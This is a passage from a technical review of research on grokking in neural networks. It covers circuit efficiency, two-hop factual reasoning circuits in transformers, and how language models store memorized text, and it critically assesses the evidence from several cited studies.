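Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked why weight decay should prefer the general circuit. In their account, training minimizes

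L = prediction error + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α is the strength of weight decay. Even a network that answers every training sum correctly can reduce its prediction error by becoming more confident. Suppose that the right answer out of 113 has a score of 10 and the others have 0. The right answer then has a probability of 99.5%. Raising its score to 15 makes this 99.997% and reduces the error by a factor of about 150. But higher scores generally require larger weights, which add to the second term. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights, and training gradually shifts weight towards the more efficient circuit.

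Each additional training example makes memorizing less efficient, because the network needs more weight to store another answer. The general rule already gives the right answer to the new example, so it needs no more weight. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. The general rule is more efficient well above that size, but below it memorizing is, and the network should not generalize, however long it trains.

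Efficiency explains why the network switches, but not why it takes so long. The delay also requires the general circuit to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, one correct everywhere and the other correct on the training data but confidently wrong elsewhere. Training adjusted only how strongly each table counted. The simulation showed grokking when the correct table was more efficient but slower to learn. When the two were equally fast, there was no delay, and when the correct table was less efficient, the simulation never generalized. This does not explain why the real circuit is slow to learn. Nanda and colleagues suggest that each part of a circuit is of little use until the other parts exist, so training at first puts only weak pressure on any of them to improve.

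To measure memorization and generalization separately, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize, and others on enough data that more than 95% of the output came from the rotation algorithm. The memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce a given score as the training set grew, while the size of the training set made no difference for the generalizing networks. The weight size needed varied considerably between runs, and some memorizing networks needed smaller weights than generalizing ones for the same score.

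The theory also predicted a more surprising effect, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained a network on the complete addition table, then continued training on only part of it. When that part was smaller than a critical size, accuracy on the omitted sums fell to nearly zero, even though the network had seen no contradictory examples. The drop was sharp and occurred at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. The theory predicts this constant threshold, because stronger weight decay penalizes both circuits more without changing which is penalized less. Jermyn likewise found that stronger weight decay did not move the transition from data-point features to general ones. Near that transition, however, neither solution fits the data exactly, so the same argument may not apply.

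Close to the critical size, the two circuits might coexist and produce middling accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training, one of them with 83% accuracy on unseen sums. This is weaker evidence than ungrokking, because the theory allows semi-grokking but does not require it. Other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before they generalized fully. Nanda and colleagues saw no generalization in 40,000 passes with 20% of the table, or about 2,600 sums, but their networks may have needed more time.

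Ungrokking strongly supports the theory because Varma and colleagues predicted it before they observed it. The theory is still incomplete, as Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues think some other effect of training also favours the general circuit in such cases.

They also point to a difference from language models. Their explanation requires two distinct groups of circuits, one quick to learn but inefficient and the other slow to learn but efficient, with nothing in between. Language modelling involves many skills, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and they expect the circuits for these to have a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies. More efficient circuits would then replace less efficient ones gradually, without a sudden jump.

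### How model size affects the two timescales

The critical dataset size also depends on the size of the model. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that a transformer with a hidden size of 64 needed about 3,000 sums to generalize almost perfectly, while one with a hidden size of 32 needed 4,000. The larger models could also memorize more, so size helps both the memorizing and the generalizing circuits.

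Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, compared how quickly models of different sizes learn each solution. They trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number p, using half the table as training data. The generalization time, T_gen, is the number of passes a model needs to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. The memorization time, T_mem, is the number it needs to fit an equally large set of random answers. For a model with P parameters, their results roughly followed

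T_gen = 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · P^(−1.11)

T_mem = 2.94 · e^(15.5f)

where f is the amount of information in the training answers as a fraction of what the model can store. They estimated this capacity at 0.785 bits per parameter, using a method based on that of Morris and colleagues.

For p = 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, so a model with 55,000 parameters should barely be able to store them. A model twice as large has more than enough capacity, but by these formulas it would need nearly 7,000 passes to memorize the answers and only about 240 to learn the rule, so it should generalize without any delay. A model five times as large would need about 65 passes to memorize and 85 to generalize, which makes grokking possible. Grokking therefore requires a model to memorize faster than it generalizes, in addition to having enough capacity to memorize.

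Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the model size at which the two measured times crossed was closely related to the size at which every run showed a delay. But grokking began in models about 32% smaller than the crossing point, and this gap changed with the training settings. The generalization time is also hard to measure separately, because a model may be memorizing at the same time.

Song and Ye used the formulas to predict that no model of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. In larger experiments they found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199 among the sizes they tried. This fits what Nanda and colleagues saw earlier, when they trained a network on 30% of the much larger addition table modulo 401 and it generalized immediately.

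Estimates of how data and width affect generalization time do not transfer well even between small networks. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria trained simpler networks without attention in 384 configurations. Doubling the data made them generalize about four times sooner, while doubling the width made them generalize only about 1.2 times sooner. In Song and Ye's formula, doubling the width of a transformer, which roughly quadruples its parameters, reduces the generalization time more than fourfold. Changing the modulus, and with it the size of the training set, has a much smaller effect. The comparison is imperfect because a larger modulus also changes the task, but the disagreement is still a good reason not to apply either formula to a language model.

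Huang and colleagues tried to bring the toy task closer to language modelling by training networks on modular addition and a pure memorization task at once. These networks had to be about 1,570 times larger than networks trained on addition alone to learn the general rule. Huang and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why some abilities appear only in large language models, which have to store many facts while they learn general skills. However, their evidence comes from one artificial mixture of tasks, in which they chose how much the networks had to memorize.

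### When the examples do not repeat

The most useful toy experiments for comparison with pretraining are those in which grokking does not occur. Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers to add five-digit numbers, continue repeated sequences and pick out a particular symbol from a list. With new examples at every step, error on training data and unseen data fell together. When the training data was limited to 700 sums, or to 512 examples for the other tasks, the networks clearly grokked all three tasks.

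Learning could still be abrupt when training examples were not repeated. In five-digit addition, each digit of the answer improved suddenly at its own time, though one of these improvements did not show in the average error because it overlapped with another. On a task with repeated sequences, the error dropped sharply when the induction circuit formed. Grokking therefore combines an abrupt improvement with a gap between results on training data and unseen data. In these experiments, only the gap required repeated examples.

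The abrupt improvement also occurs in language models. Barez and colleagues describe induction heads forming in one group of models between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models' use of earlier text improved sharply at the same time, but the overall error curve showed only a small bump. The individual heads may change more gradually. In controlled experiments that Barez and colleagues cite, many heads slowly developed similar behaviour, and their combined effect produced the jump.

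Huang and colleagues also studied a network that, like a language model, had more data than it could memorize. They trained a transformer with a hidden size of 8 on 3,000 sums. In some runs it first memorized part of the training set and then improved on both the training sums and the unseen ones, a pattern they call "progression". The weights grew during the improvement, whereas in grokking they shrink. Learning the general rule reduced the prediction error directly, so weight decay did not have to remove memorized answers that fit the training set perfectly but required large weights. Progression is probably a closer parallel than grokking to pretraining on mostly new text.

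### Delayed gains in OLMoE

*Grokking in Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2026), the published version of the local grokking study described earlier, provides the main evidence for grokking in a large language model. The study's 7-billion-parameter model, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

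The researchers took 10,000 training texts and 10,000 test questions from each of four domains: mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. For each text, they recorded the checkpoint from which the model's error stayed low, and for each question, the checkpoint from which the model's answers stayed correct. They then matched groups of texts with groups of questions by similarity in meaning.

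In mathematics, Li and colleagues show four matched groups:

| Training texts reach a stable low error | Matched questions become consistently correct | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5,000 | Step 125,000 | 120,000 steps |
| Step 125,000 | Step 490,000 | 365,000 steps |
| Step 245,000 | Step 615,000 | 370,000 steps |
| Step 370,000 | Step 855,000 | 485,000 steps |

The checkpoints are about 120,000 steps apart, so the shortest delay is a single interval between checkpoints. The definition is a greater problem because it compares two different tasks, predicting the next word on a page about mathematics and solving a mathematics problem. The first may simply be easier, so a model that had memorized nothing could show the same delay. In modular addition, the training sums and the unseen sums are equally hard, so only memorization can explain why a network gets the training sums right and the unseen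 sums wrong.

The changes inside OLMoE are more informative. Li and colleagues recorded each text's pathway, meaning the experts that handled it at every layer, and counted the changes needed to turn one text's pathway into another's. Pathways at first became more different. After the error on a group of texts levelled off, the pathways for those texts became more alike, particularly in the early layers, but diverged in the last layer. They interpret this as a move from separate treatment of each text to shared computation. Pathways for texts from different domains showed no steady convergence, so a general change in the router is an unlikely explanation. A smaller model they trained from scratch showed the same pattern.

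Across checkpoints, the difference in pathways correlated with test accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98, much more strongly than training error did in most domains. But these figures come from at most ten checkpoints of one run, and exclude checkpoints from before accuracy began to rise steadily. With so few points, any two quantities that each move steadily in one direction will correlate strongly. Li and colleagues also cite experiments on other models in which encouraging similar pathways for related examples improved generalization, which is some evidence of a causal link. Shared pathways show that the model processes related texts in similar ways, but they don't establish that it previously relied on memorized answers.

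### Exposed and unexposed phrases

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) makes two other objections to the OLMoE study. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it, so it is unclear whether pretraining alone produced the delay. They also defined grokking from the training error, without a validation set (unseen examples of the same task).

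Muckatira and colleagues built a substitute for this missing division. They used BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. For each pair, they identified the shortest phrase needed to recognize the error, here "Paula reference", and its correct counterpart, "Paula references". They counted a pair as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and used the remaining pairs as the validation set.

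Language models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters were trained for 2,000 steps on ordinary web text. In five of the six grammatical phenomena that met the study's criteria, the 60-million-parameter model, which was trained three times, usually reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before it did on unexposed ones. There was no lag in the sixth, agreement between words such as "this" and the following noun.

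To test whether the lag was an accident of how they had divided the pairs, they randomly divided the pairs 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same. In each of the five phenomena, the real lag was significantly longer than the random ones in at least two runs. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that exposure to the exact phrase caused the lag. Phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain more common words, which the model learns sooner. A stronger test would compare exposed and unexposed phrases made of equally common words.

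The definition of exposure is also loose. A phrase counts as exposed if it occurs anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so the model may do well on a pair before it has read the phrase. Muckatira and colleagues acknowledge that unexposed phrases may follow a rule the model has seen many times in other sentences. They selected the six phenomena from the 67 in BLiMP by excluding 19 that the models learned too early and 27 on which the models never reached 80%, then others for reasons such as having too few exposed pairs. These criteria did not require exposed pairs to improve first, but with so many phenomena excluded, it is unclear how common the lag is.

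The smallest model reached 80% on unexposed pairs earlier than the largest on most of the phenomena. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that limited capacity forces small models to find general patterns sooner. This would fit the immediate generalization that Song and Ye saw in small networks. But the largest model also trained with half the learning rate, which could explain the difference by itself.

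The table compares what counts as grokking in the three settings.

| | Small arithmetic networks | OLMoE | Small language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of memorization | Correct answers to training sums | Stable low error on a training text | 80% accuracy on exposed pairs |
| Sign of generalization | Correct answers to unseen sums | Correct answers to related questions after fine-tuning | 80% accuracy on unexposed pairs |
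| Same task for both | Yes | No | Yes |
| Typical delay | Thousands of passes over the data | 120,000 to 485,000 steps in mathematics | A few hundred steps |

The grammar experiment is closer to the original definition of grokking, but its lag is short and its models are small. The OLMoE experiment uses a realistic model but changes the definition. Barez and colleagues therefore still seem right that research has not shown quantitative grokking results to carry over to large-scale pretraining. Neither study tests whether pretraining has a critical dataset size, or whether weight decay removes memorized answers during pretraining.

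### Structure that forms before a skill

The idea that internal changes can come before changes in behaviour has better support. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes models learning to recall facts about individuals. Their recall plateaued for part of training, while they developed attention patterns that support recall. To test whether these patterns mattered, the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a reference model from different points in training, expecting patterns from later in the plateau to make the facts easier to learn. The results support the conclusion that the recall circuit forms during the plateau, although the evidence is more direct for a general attention-based circuit than for the exact circuit they had proposed.

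Unlike a grokking network, which forms the circuit after it has already learned the training answers by another route, the model here reaches its plateau before it can recall the facts at all. A hidden circuit therefore does not imply that the model has memorized anything first.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) went further and intervened on the internal structure of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words, during training. Some of BERT's attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, for example by connecting a verb to its object. The researchers measured how well these connections matched the grammatical structure of sentences. The match improved abruptly during a steep drop in the model's error, and accuracy on BLiMP rose soon afterwards, during the same drop. The order was the same in all three training runs.

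They then added a term to the training objective that penalized attention between grammatically related words. With this penalty throughout training, neither the grammatical heads nor the more complex grammatical skills developed. This is better evidence than the order of events alone, but the penalty also made it harder for the model to use related words for other purposes and worsened its overall predictions. The measured strength of the grammatical heads also did not predict which of several separately trained models was better at grammar.

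When Chen and colleagues applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps, the models instead did better than ordinary ones for a long time, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Continuing the penalty beyond about step 6,000 caused lasting harm. Chen and colleagues think that the grammatical heads compete with another strategy that also helps the model predict words, and that the model learns this strategy sooner when those heads are absent. Both the heads and this strategy are ways of processing ordinary text, and there is no indication that the strategy consists of memorized answers.

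## Circuits for combining two facts

Suppose a model has learned that "Barack's wife is Michelle" and that "Michelle was born in 1964". When asked what year Barack's wife was born, it could write out that his wife is Michelle before giving the year, or it could answer "1964" immediately. To answer immediately without having stored the answer, its layers must first identify Michelle and then look up her birth year. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning, and they call Michelle, who connects the two facts, the bridge entity.

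Small transformers can learn two-hop reasoning by grokking, as they do modular addition. Two-hop reasoning is closer to what language models do, because the model still needs its stored facts after it learns the rule for combining them. It cannot work out whom Barack Obama married from a rule, the way a network that has learned modular addition can work out a sum it had memorized.

### Two lookups in sequence

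In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 random facts, for 40,000 in total. The training data included every fact by itself, along with about 274,000 questions that each combined two facts, and their answers. But 2,000 of the facts (5%) never appeared in these questions.

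The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on unseen combinations of non-isolated facts never exceeded 9.2%, but it was almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Its accuracy on questions that combined two isolated facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and causal intervention to find the circuit. The logit lens converts an activation from a middle layer into the token that the model would produce if that layer were the last. Causal intervention replaces the model's activations with activations from a slightly different question.

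For the input "Barack, wife, born", the first five layers look up the first fact and leave a representation of Michelle at the position of "wife". The last three layers combine this with "born" and look up 1964.

When grokking began, the logit lens already showed Michelle at layer 5, but that activation had very little effect on the answer. Its effect grew as the model generalized, so grokking seems mainly to have added the second lookup. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*. While their model was still memorizing, they could read the bridge entity from layer 5 in 92% of cases for facts that also appeared in training questions. But when they copied that activation into another question, the model almost never changed its answer to match the new bridge entity. Being able to read the bridge entity is therefore weak evidence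 that a model uses it.

Wang and colleagues attribute the transition to circuit efficiency, as Varma and colleagues did for modular addition. A model that memorizes has to store the 40,000 facts and another 274,000 answers, for a total of 314,000 items. The two-step circuit stores the 40,000 facts in its early layers and a second copy of at most 38,000 of them in its later layers, for a total of at most 78,000.

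### Why the second fact is harder

The need for a second copy also explains why the model failed on the isolated facts. During training, the later layers only had to look up facts that came second in a question. The isolated facts never came second, so training didn't store copies of them in those layers.

Ye and colleagues tested this by removing some facts from the second position in every training question while leaving them in the first. The model then failed on unseen questions that needed those facts in the second position, but it could still use them in the first. With long enough training, it could even use an isolated fact in the first position.

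Transformers can combine isolated facts when the order of the lookups does not matter. Wang and colleagues trained a model to compare two entities, for example by age. After grokking, the model succeeded with isolated facts. It looked up both ages in parallel in its early layers, where it had stored every fact, and then compared them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, give a more specific reason for the failure in sequential lookups. When a model answers a question about a single fact, its early layers find the answer, so the later layers learn to convert it into an output but don't learn to look anything up. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained just the later layers on the isolated facts, giving them the model's internal representation of each entity instead of its name. This substantially improved results on two-fact questions, even though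 the additional training included none.

They also tried sharing weights, so that the model ran the same four layers twice. The second pass can then look up every fact that the first pass can, provided that the representation of Michelle resembles the one the model forms when it reads her name. The similarity between these representations, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, was about zero in the ordinary model and 0.81 with shared weights. The table shows how sharing weights affected accuracy on unseen questions.

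| First fact | Second fact | Separate weights, artificial facts | Shared weights, artificial facts | Shared weights, facts from Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in combinations | Seen in combinations | Almost perfect | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Seen in combinations | Partial success | 97% | 98% |
| Seen in combinations | Isolated | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

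### The same circuit without the wait

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether transformers with shared weights need long training to combine isolated facts. Their artificial world was the same size as that of Wang and colleagues, with 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts, and 5% of the facts were again isolated.

The model fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct bridge entity began to appear consistently in its middle layers when it processed questions about isolated facts. The model learned only gradually to use the bridge entity to answer correctly, and its accuracy stabilized after about a million steps.

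He and colleagues then trained a model with full supervision. They added training questions that used the isolated facts needed for the test questions in both positions, always paired with a fact that was not isolated. They kept the test questions out of training. Within 300,000 steps, whenever this model answered a test question correctly, the right bridge entity was present in its middle layers. He and colleagues conclude that it had learned the same circuit as the grokked model. In their view, the circuit forms early for facts that appear in many combinations, and grokking is the slow process of connecting the remaining facts to it.

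A third model was trained on additional questions that used the isolated facts only in the second position. Its accuracy on unseen questions rose late in training, as in grokking, but the correct bridge entity did not appear in its middle layers. He and colleagues call such models "fake grokked" but do not identify how these models get their answers.

These comparisons rely on the logit lens, which is a weakness given Ye and colleagues' findings. Researchers using it may find a bridge entity that the model doesn't use, or miss one that the model uses in a form they can't read. The next experiment by He and colleagues avoids this problem because it tests behaviour.

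The researchers fine-tuned the models on 2,000 new facts about the same entities. To prevent forgetting, they included 8,000 old facts and the two-fact questions those facts could answer, but no questions involving the new facts. The models with the circuit could often use a new fact in the first position immediately, but could not use one in the second position, even when they had found the correct bridge entity. The fake-grokked models memorized the new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones.

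This is good evidence that two models with similar accuracy can work differently inside. It also shows that the circuit is less general than "two-hop reasoning" suggests, because a model that had learned to combine facts still could not combine every new fact. According to He and colleagues, using new facts in the second position would require either another period of grokking or many more examples. Their results apply only to transformers that share weights across layers. They did not test whether the same dissociations occur in standard transformers, which have separate weights in each layer.

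### Two-hop reasoning in pretrained models

Two-hop reasoning is hard to test on real facts because the answer may already appear in the training text. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) therefore fine-tuned four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about invented people. One fact gave a person's spouse and another gave the spouse's city of birth. The training data also included hundreds of worked two-hop examples about other invented people.

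The models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the intermediate step. When they didn't write it out, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect gave the correct city barely more probability than a city taken from another question.

Balesni and colleagues then tried to put the facts in the right order inside Llama 3 8B by training only the early layers on the spouses and only later layers on the cities. This should have helped if the only problem were that the later layers lacked the second fact, but it didn't. Training in stages also weakened the model's recall of the facts, so the test isn't entirely clean. Still, the result fits the explanation by Zhang and colleagues that the later layers must also learn to start a lookup from an internal representation. Balesni and colleagues suspect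 a similar mismatch between how the model represents the bridge entity as an output and as an input. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) proposes that pretraining partly reduces this mismatch by teaching models to map an entity to itself, as they do when they repeat a name.

The models did better when only one of the facts was new. In one test, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B the favourite programming languages of invented people, then asked who had created a given person's favourite language. Across 17 such sets of facts, the model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the relevant facts from pretraining. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out any reasoning. Because the people were invented, the model could not have memorized these answers, so this is strong evidence that a pretrained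 language model can do two-hop reasoning.

Balesni and colleagues found this success surprising and did not explain it, but results from the small models suggest an explanation. In all 17 sets, the new fact came first and the fact from pretraining second, the order that worked for He and colleagues. During pretraining, the model probably had to recall the creator of a well-known language in many contexts, including some where the text did not name the language directly. Reversing the order, with a familiar fact first and a new one second, would test this explanation. If the asymmetry transfers, accuracy should fall sharply.

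Llama 3 8B also had some success combining two new facts when both were in the same training document or in the prompt. Success when the facts share a document is weaker evidence that the model does two lookups, because it can learn to associate the first person directly with the city.

Models can be slow to learn two-hop reasoning even when both facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text. The test gave three people's birth years and stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. The models had to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group, with a one in three chance of guessing correctly. Most models scored close to chance. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to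 the prompt removed most of this advantage. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn the skill, so the result is evidence about how readily pretraining produces it, not about a permanent limit.

A model with a two-hop circuit may not always use it. Lindsey and colleagues found both two-hop circuits and direct shortcuts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This differs from the simplest account of grokking, in which the efficient circuit eventually replaces the memorizing one.

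### Grokking with real-world facts

One reason ordinary text might not produce a two-hop circuit is that it contains too few combinations of facts. A first fact can be combined only with facts about its bridge entity. In the artificial world, each entity had 20 facts, so Wang and colleagues could include many two-fact questions for every fact. *2WikiMultiHopQA*, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, has only about one such question for every two facts.

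In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) used a language model to invent more facts and questions, raising the ratio to between six and eight questions per fact. They then trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 for up to 300,000 steps. The table shows the model's accuracy on questions about facts that had not appeared in any training combination.

| Task | Original data | With added facts and questions |
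|---|---|---|
| Comparison, such as whether two places are in the same country | 59% | 96% |
| Composition, such as when someone's wife was born | 3% | 7% |

The model trained on the larger set also answered 93% of composition questions correctly when the facts they required had appeared in other combinations. Comparison extends to isolated facts but sequential lookup does not, which is the same pattern Wang and colleagues found with artificial facts.

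Abramov and colleagues present their work as extending grokking to real-world data, which is fair for comparison. But they trained the model from scratch on a few thousand selected questions, many of them invented for the purpose. This was still toy-model training, although the facts came from the real world. They left the study of the model's circuit to future work.

### Facts that a model knows but cannot use

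In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six pretrained Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They taught each model 1,000 biomedical or academic facts, such as which gene a tissue expresses and which drug targets that gene. The models could recall at least 97% of the facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that required chaining two of them. Accuracy was 77% to 98% when the models had to find an entity that two facts had in common. That entity was the answer to each of the individual questions, so the models did not have to use it for another lookup.

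Dai and colleagues tested whether the models had the necessary information by copying the representation of the first entity in a question from one layer to another within the same model. Although this adds no outside information, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on chained biomedical questions from 11% to 54%. Copying from early or late layers into the middle ones worked best. They conclude that fine-tuning had stored the facts in layers where the model's existing reasoning circuits could not use them.

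The 54% is an upper bound, because a question counted as solved if any pair of layers produced the right answer. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so each question had 1,296 chances. Copying in a representation from an unrelated question raised accuracy to only 18%, but this control had one attempt per layer instead of one per pair, so part of the difference may come from the number of attempts.

Their training experiment is more convincing. They fine-tuned models with an additional term that made the middle layer's representation of the first entity resemble a later layer's. They chose the layers in advance and changed nothing during testing. Accuracy on chained questions rose from about 10% to 19% in Qwen2.5-3B, and by about a fifth in two Llama models. Applying the same term to the words just before the entity did not help. This supports the idea that the location of a representation matters,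 but the models still failed most of the questions, so location is probably not the only problem.

### What a delay reveals about the circuit

How long a model takes to generalize depends heavily on its training data. When Wang and colleagues gave their model 18 two-fact questions for every fact that was not isolated, it reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen questions before it had finished fitting the training set, so the long delay disappeared. When they kept this ratio fixed and changed the number of entities, the relative delay stayed about the same. In modular addition, by contrast, the size of the training set is critical. It makes sense that the ratio matters more here than the number of entities, because more entities bring new facts that both circuits have to store, while more questions per fact add only to what the memorizing circuit has to store.

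A model that generalizes without a delay may therefore have the same circuit as one that groks, while the fake-grokked models had the delay without the expected circuit. Late improvement on unseen questions shows that a model is doing more than reproducing its training answers, but not how it finds the new answers or whether the same method will work for facts it learns later.

Fine-tuned language models can have a similar delay for another reason. Dai and colleagues trained some models on only the facts needed for a single question. With a lightweight form of fine-tuning, the models memorized the facts after about 10 passes and could eventually answer about a third of the chained questions, typically five or six passes after memorization. If Dai and colleagues are right, the models already had a circuit for combining facts, and the delay was the time it took for the new facts to reach it,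 even though it looks like a small case of grokking on a graph.

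## How language models store memorized text

If the findings from toy models transferred, a language model that can recite a software licence and a poem would store the two separately. In Jermyn's networks, an example repeated often enough got its own direction alongside the general features, and grokking networks lose their memorized answers without losing the ability to add. A language model has thousands of dimensions, so a memorized passage's direction should overlap only slightly with the others. Researchers could then find and remove the components that store one passage without affecting anything else the model had learned.

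This prediction has two parts: that models store memorized text separately from their general skills, and that removing the text doesn't harm those skills. Either can be true without the other. For example, a model might use its general skills to recall memorized text, even if removing that text would leave the skills intact.

### Splitting the weights by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) looks for memorized text in the weights of OLMo 2 7B, a language model with public training data. The method uses the curvature of the model's prediction error. Training brings the weights close to a minimum of this error. From there, a small change to the weights raises the error steeply in some directions, which have high curvature, and hardly changes it in others, which are called flat.

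For a single memorized passage, the loss curves sharply along some directions in weight space, because even a small change to the weights can spoil an exact match. These directions differ from passage to passage, so when curvature is averaged over many texts, they look flatter than directions that all the passages share. Suppose that each of 1,000 passages has its own direction, with a curvature of 50 for that passage and zero for the others, and that all the passages share one further direction, with a curvature of 1 for each of them. On average, each passage's own direction has a curvature of only 0.05, while the shared direction still has a curvature of 1.

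Computing all the curvatures of a large model exactly is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. At each weight matrix W, they recorded the activations a that enter it and the gradients g at its output, which measure how the error would change if the output changed. They then computed two matrices:

A = average of aaᵀ

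G = average of ggᵀ

The eigenvectors vⱼ of A are the main directions of the inputs, and the eigenvalue μⱼ measures how strong the inputs are along vⱼ. The eigenvectors uᵢ of G are directions in the output, and λᵢ measures how sensitive the error is along uᵢ. This gives a way to split the weight matrix into components:

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

Each component turns activity along one input direction into activity along one output direction, and its average curvature is roughly λᵢμⱼ. Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the weight matrices around the neurons in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of a 32-layer model. The split itself doesn't require a list of memorized texts, but they used one to choose which layers to edit.

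Memorized and ordinary text differed only moderately in the directions they activated. At layer 22, activity along the flatter half of the input directions was 23% stronger for memorized text, while activity along the steepest tenth was 26% stronger for ordinary text. A data-point feature in the toy model is far more selective. However, these figures are averages over large groups of directions and could hide a few very selective ones.

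### What the edit removes

The edit almost eliminated recitation. The table shows the results for OLMo 2 7B on memorized text and on a selection of other tasks.

| Task | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
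| Trivia questions, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia questions, with a source to read | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Logical deduction about three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

The result for quotations is the most impressive, because Merullo and colleagues had not used the quotations to choose their settings. A competing method, BalancedSubnet, learns from examples of memorized text which weights to switch off. It reduced recitation of training passages to 6%, but the model still recited 60% of the quotations. The curvature edit therefore removes something that many memorized passages have in common, or at least affects them all.

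However, the edit also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, from 19.0 to 22.8. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model's recall of facts declined most for the rarer kinds. Its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original model, while its accuracy at naming a country's largest city hardly changed.

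It's also unclear how much the success depends on curvature. Merullo and colleagues tried a simpler edit that ignores the error and deletes the weakest components of the weight matrix. With a layer and settings chosen for it, this edit did about as well on the 7-billion-parameter model, leaving 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations. Curvature had a clearer advantage on the quotations in a 1-billion-parameter model, where 28% survived the curvature edit and 40% survived the simpler one. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that either edit erases the memorized text, which might resurface after further training.

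The separation was cleanest in an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. After the edit, the classifier gave the memorized label to 3.5% of these images, down from 82%. It gave two thirds of them their true label, which it had never seen for those images. Accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 72%, so removing memorization improved the general skill in this case. But a random label is unrelated to its image, whereas a memorized paragraph follows the same grammar as other paragraphs.

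### Frequent and rare passages in Pythia

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tracked memorization during the training of Pythia, a family of models with public training data and saved checkpoints. They counted a sequence as memorized if the finished model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They called this recitation if the sequence occurs more than five times in the training data, and recollection if it is rarer. For each model, they sampled 32 memorized sequences of each kind, along with the same number of frequent and rare sequences that the model had not memorized.

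In the 1-billion-parameter model, the error on recited sequences had diverged from the error on the comparison sequences by step 256. The error on recollected sequences had done so by step 1,000, still within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in memorized sequences, almost twice the share it predicted correctly in the others. Its performance on BLiMP, the grammar test, levelled off at about the same time. Memorization and basic grammar thus developed together, whereas a grokking network memorizes long before it generalizes.

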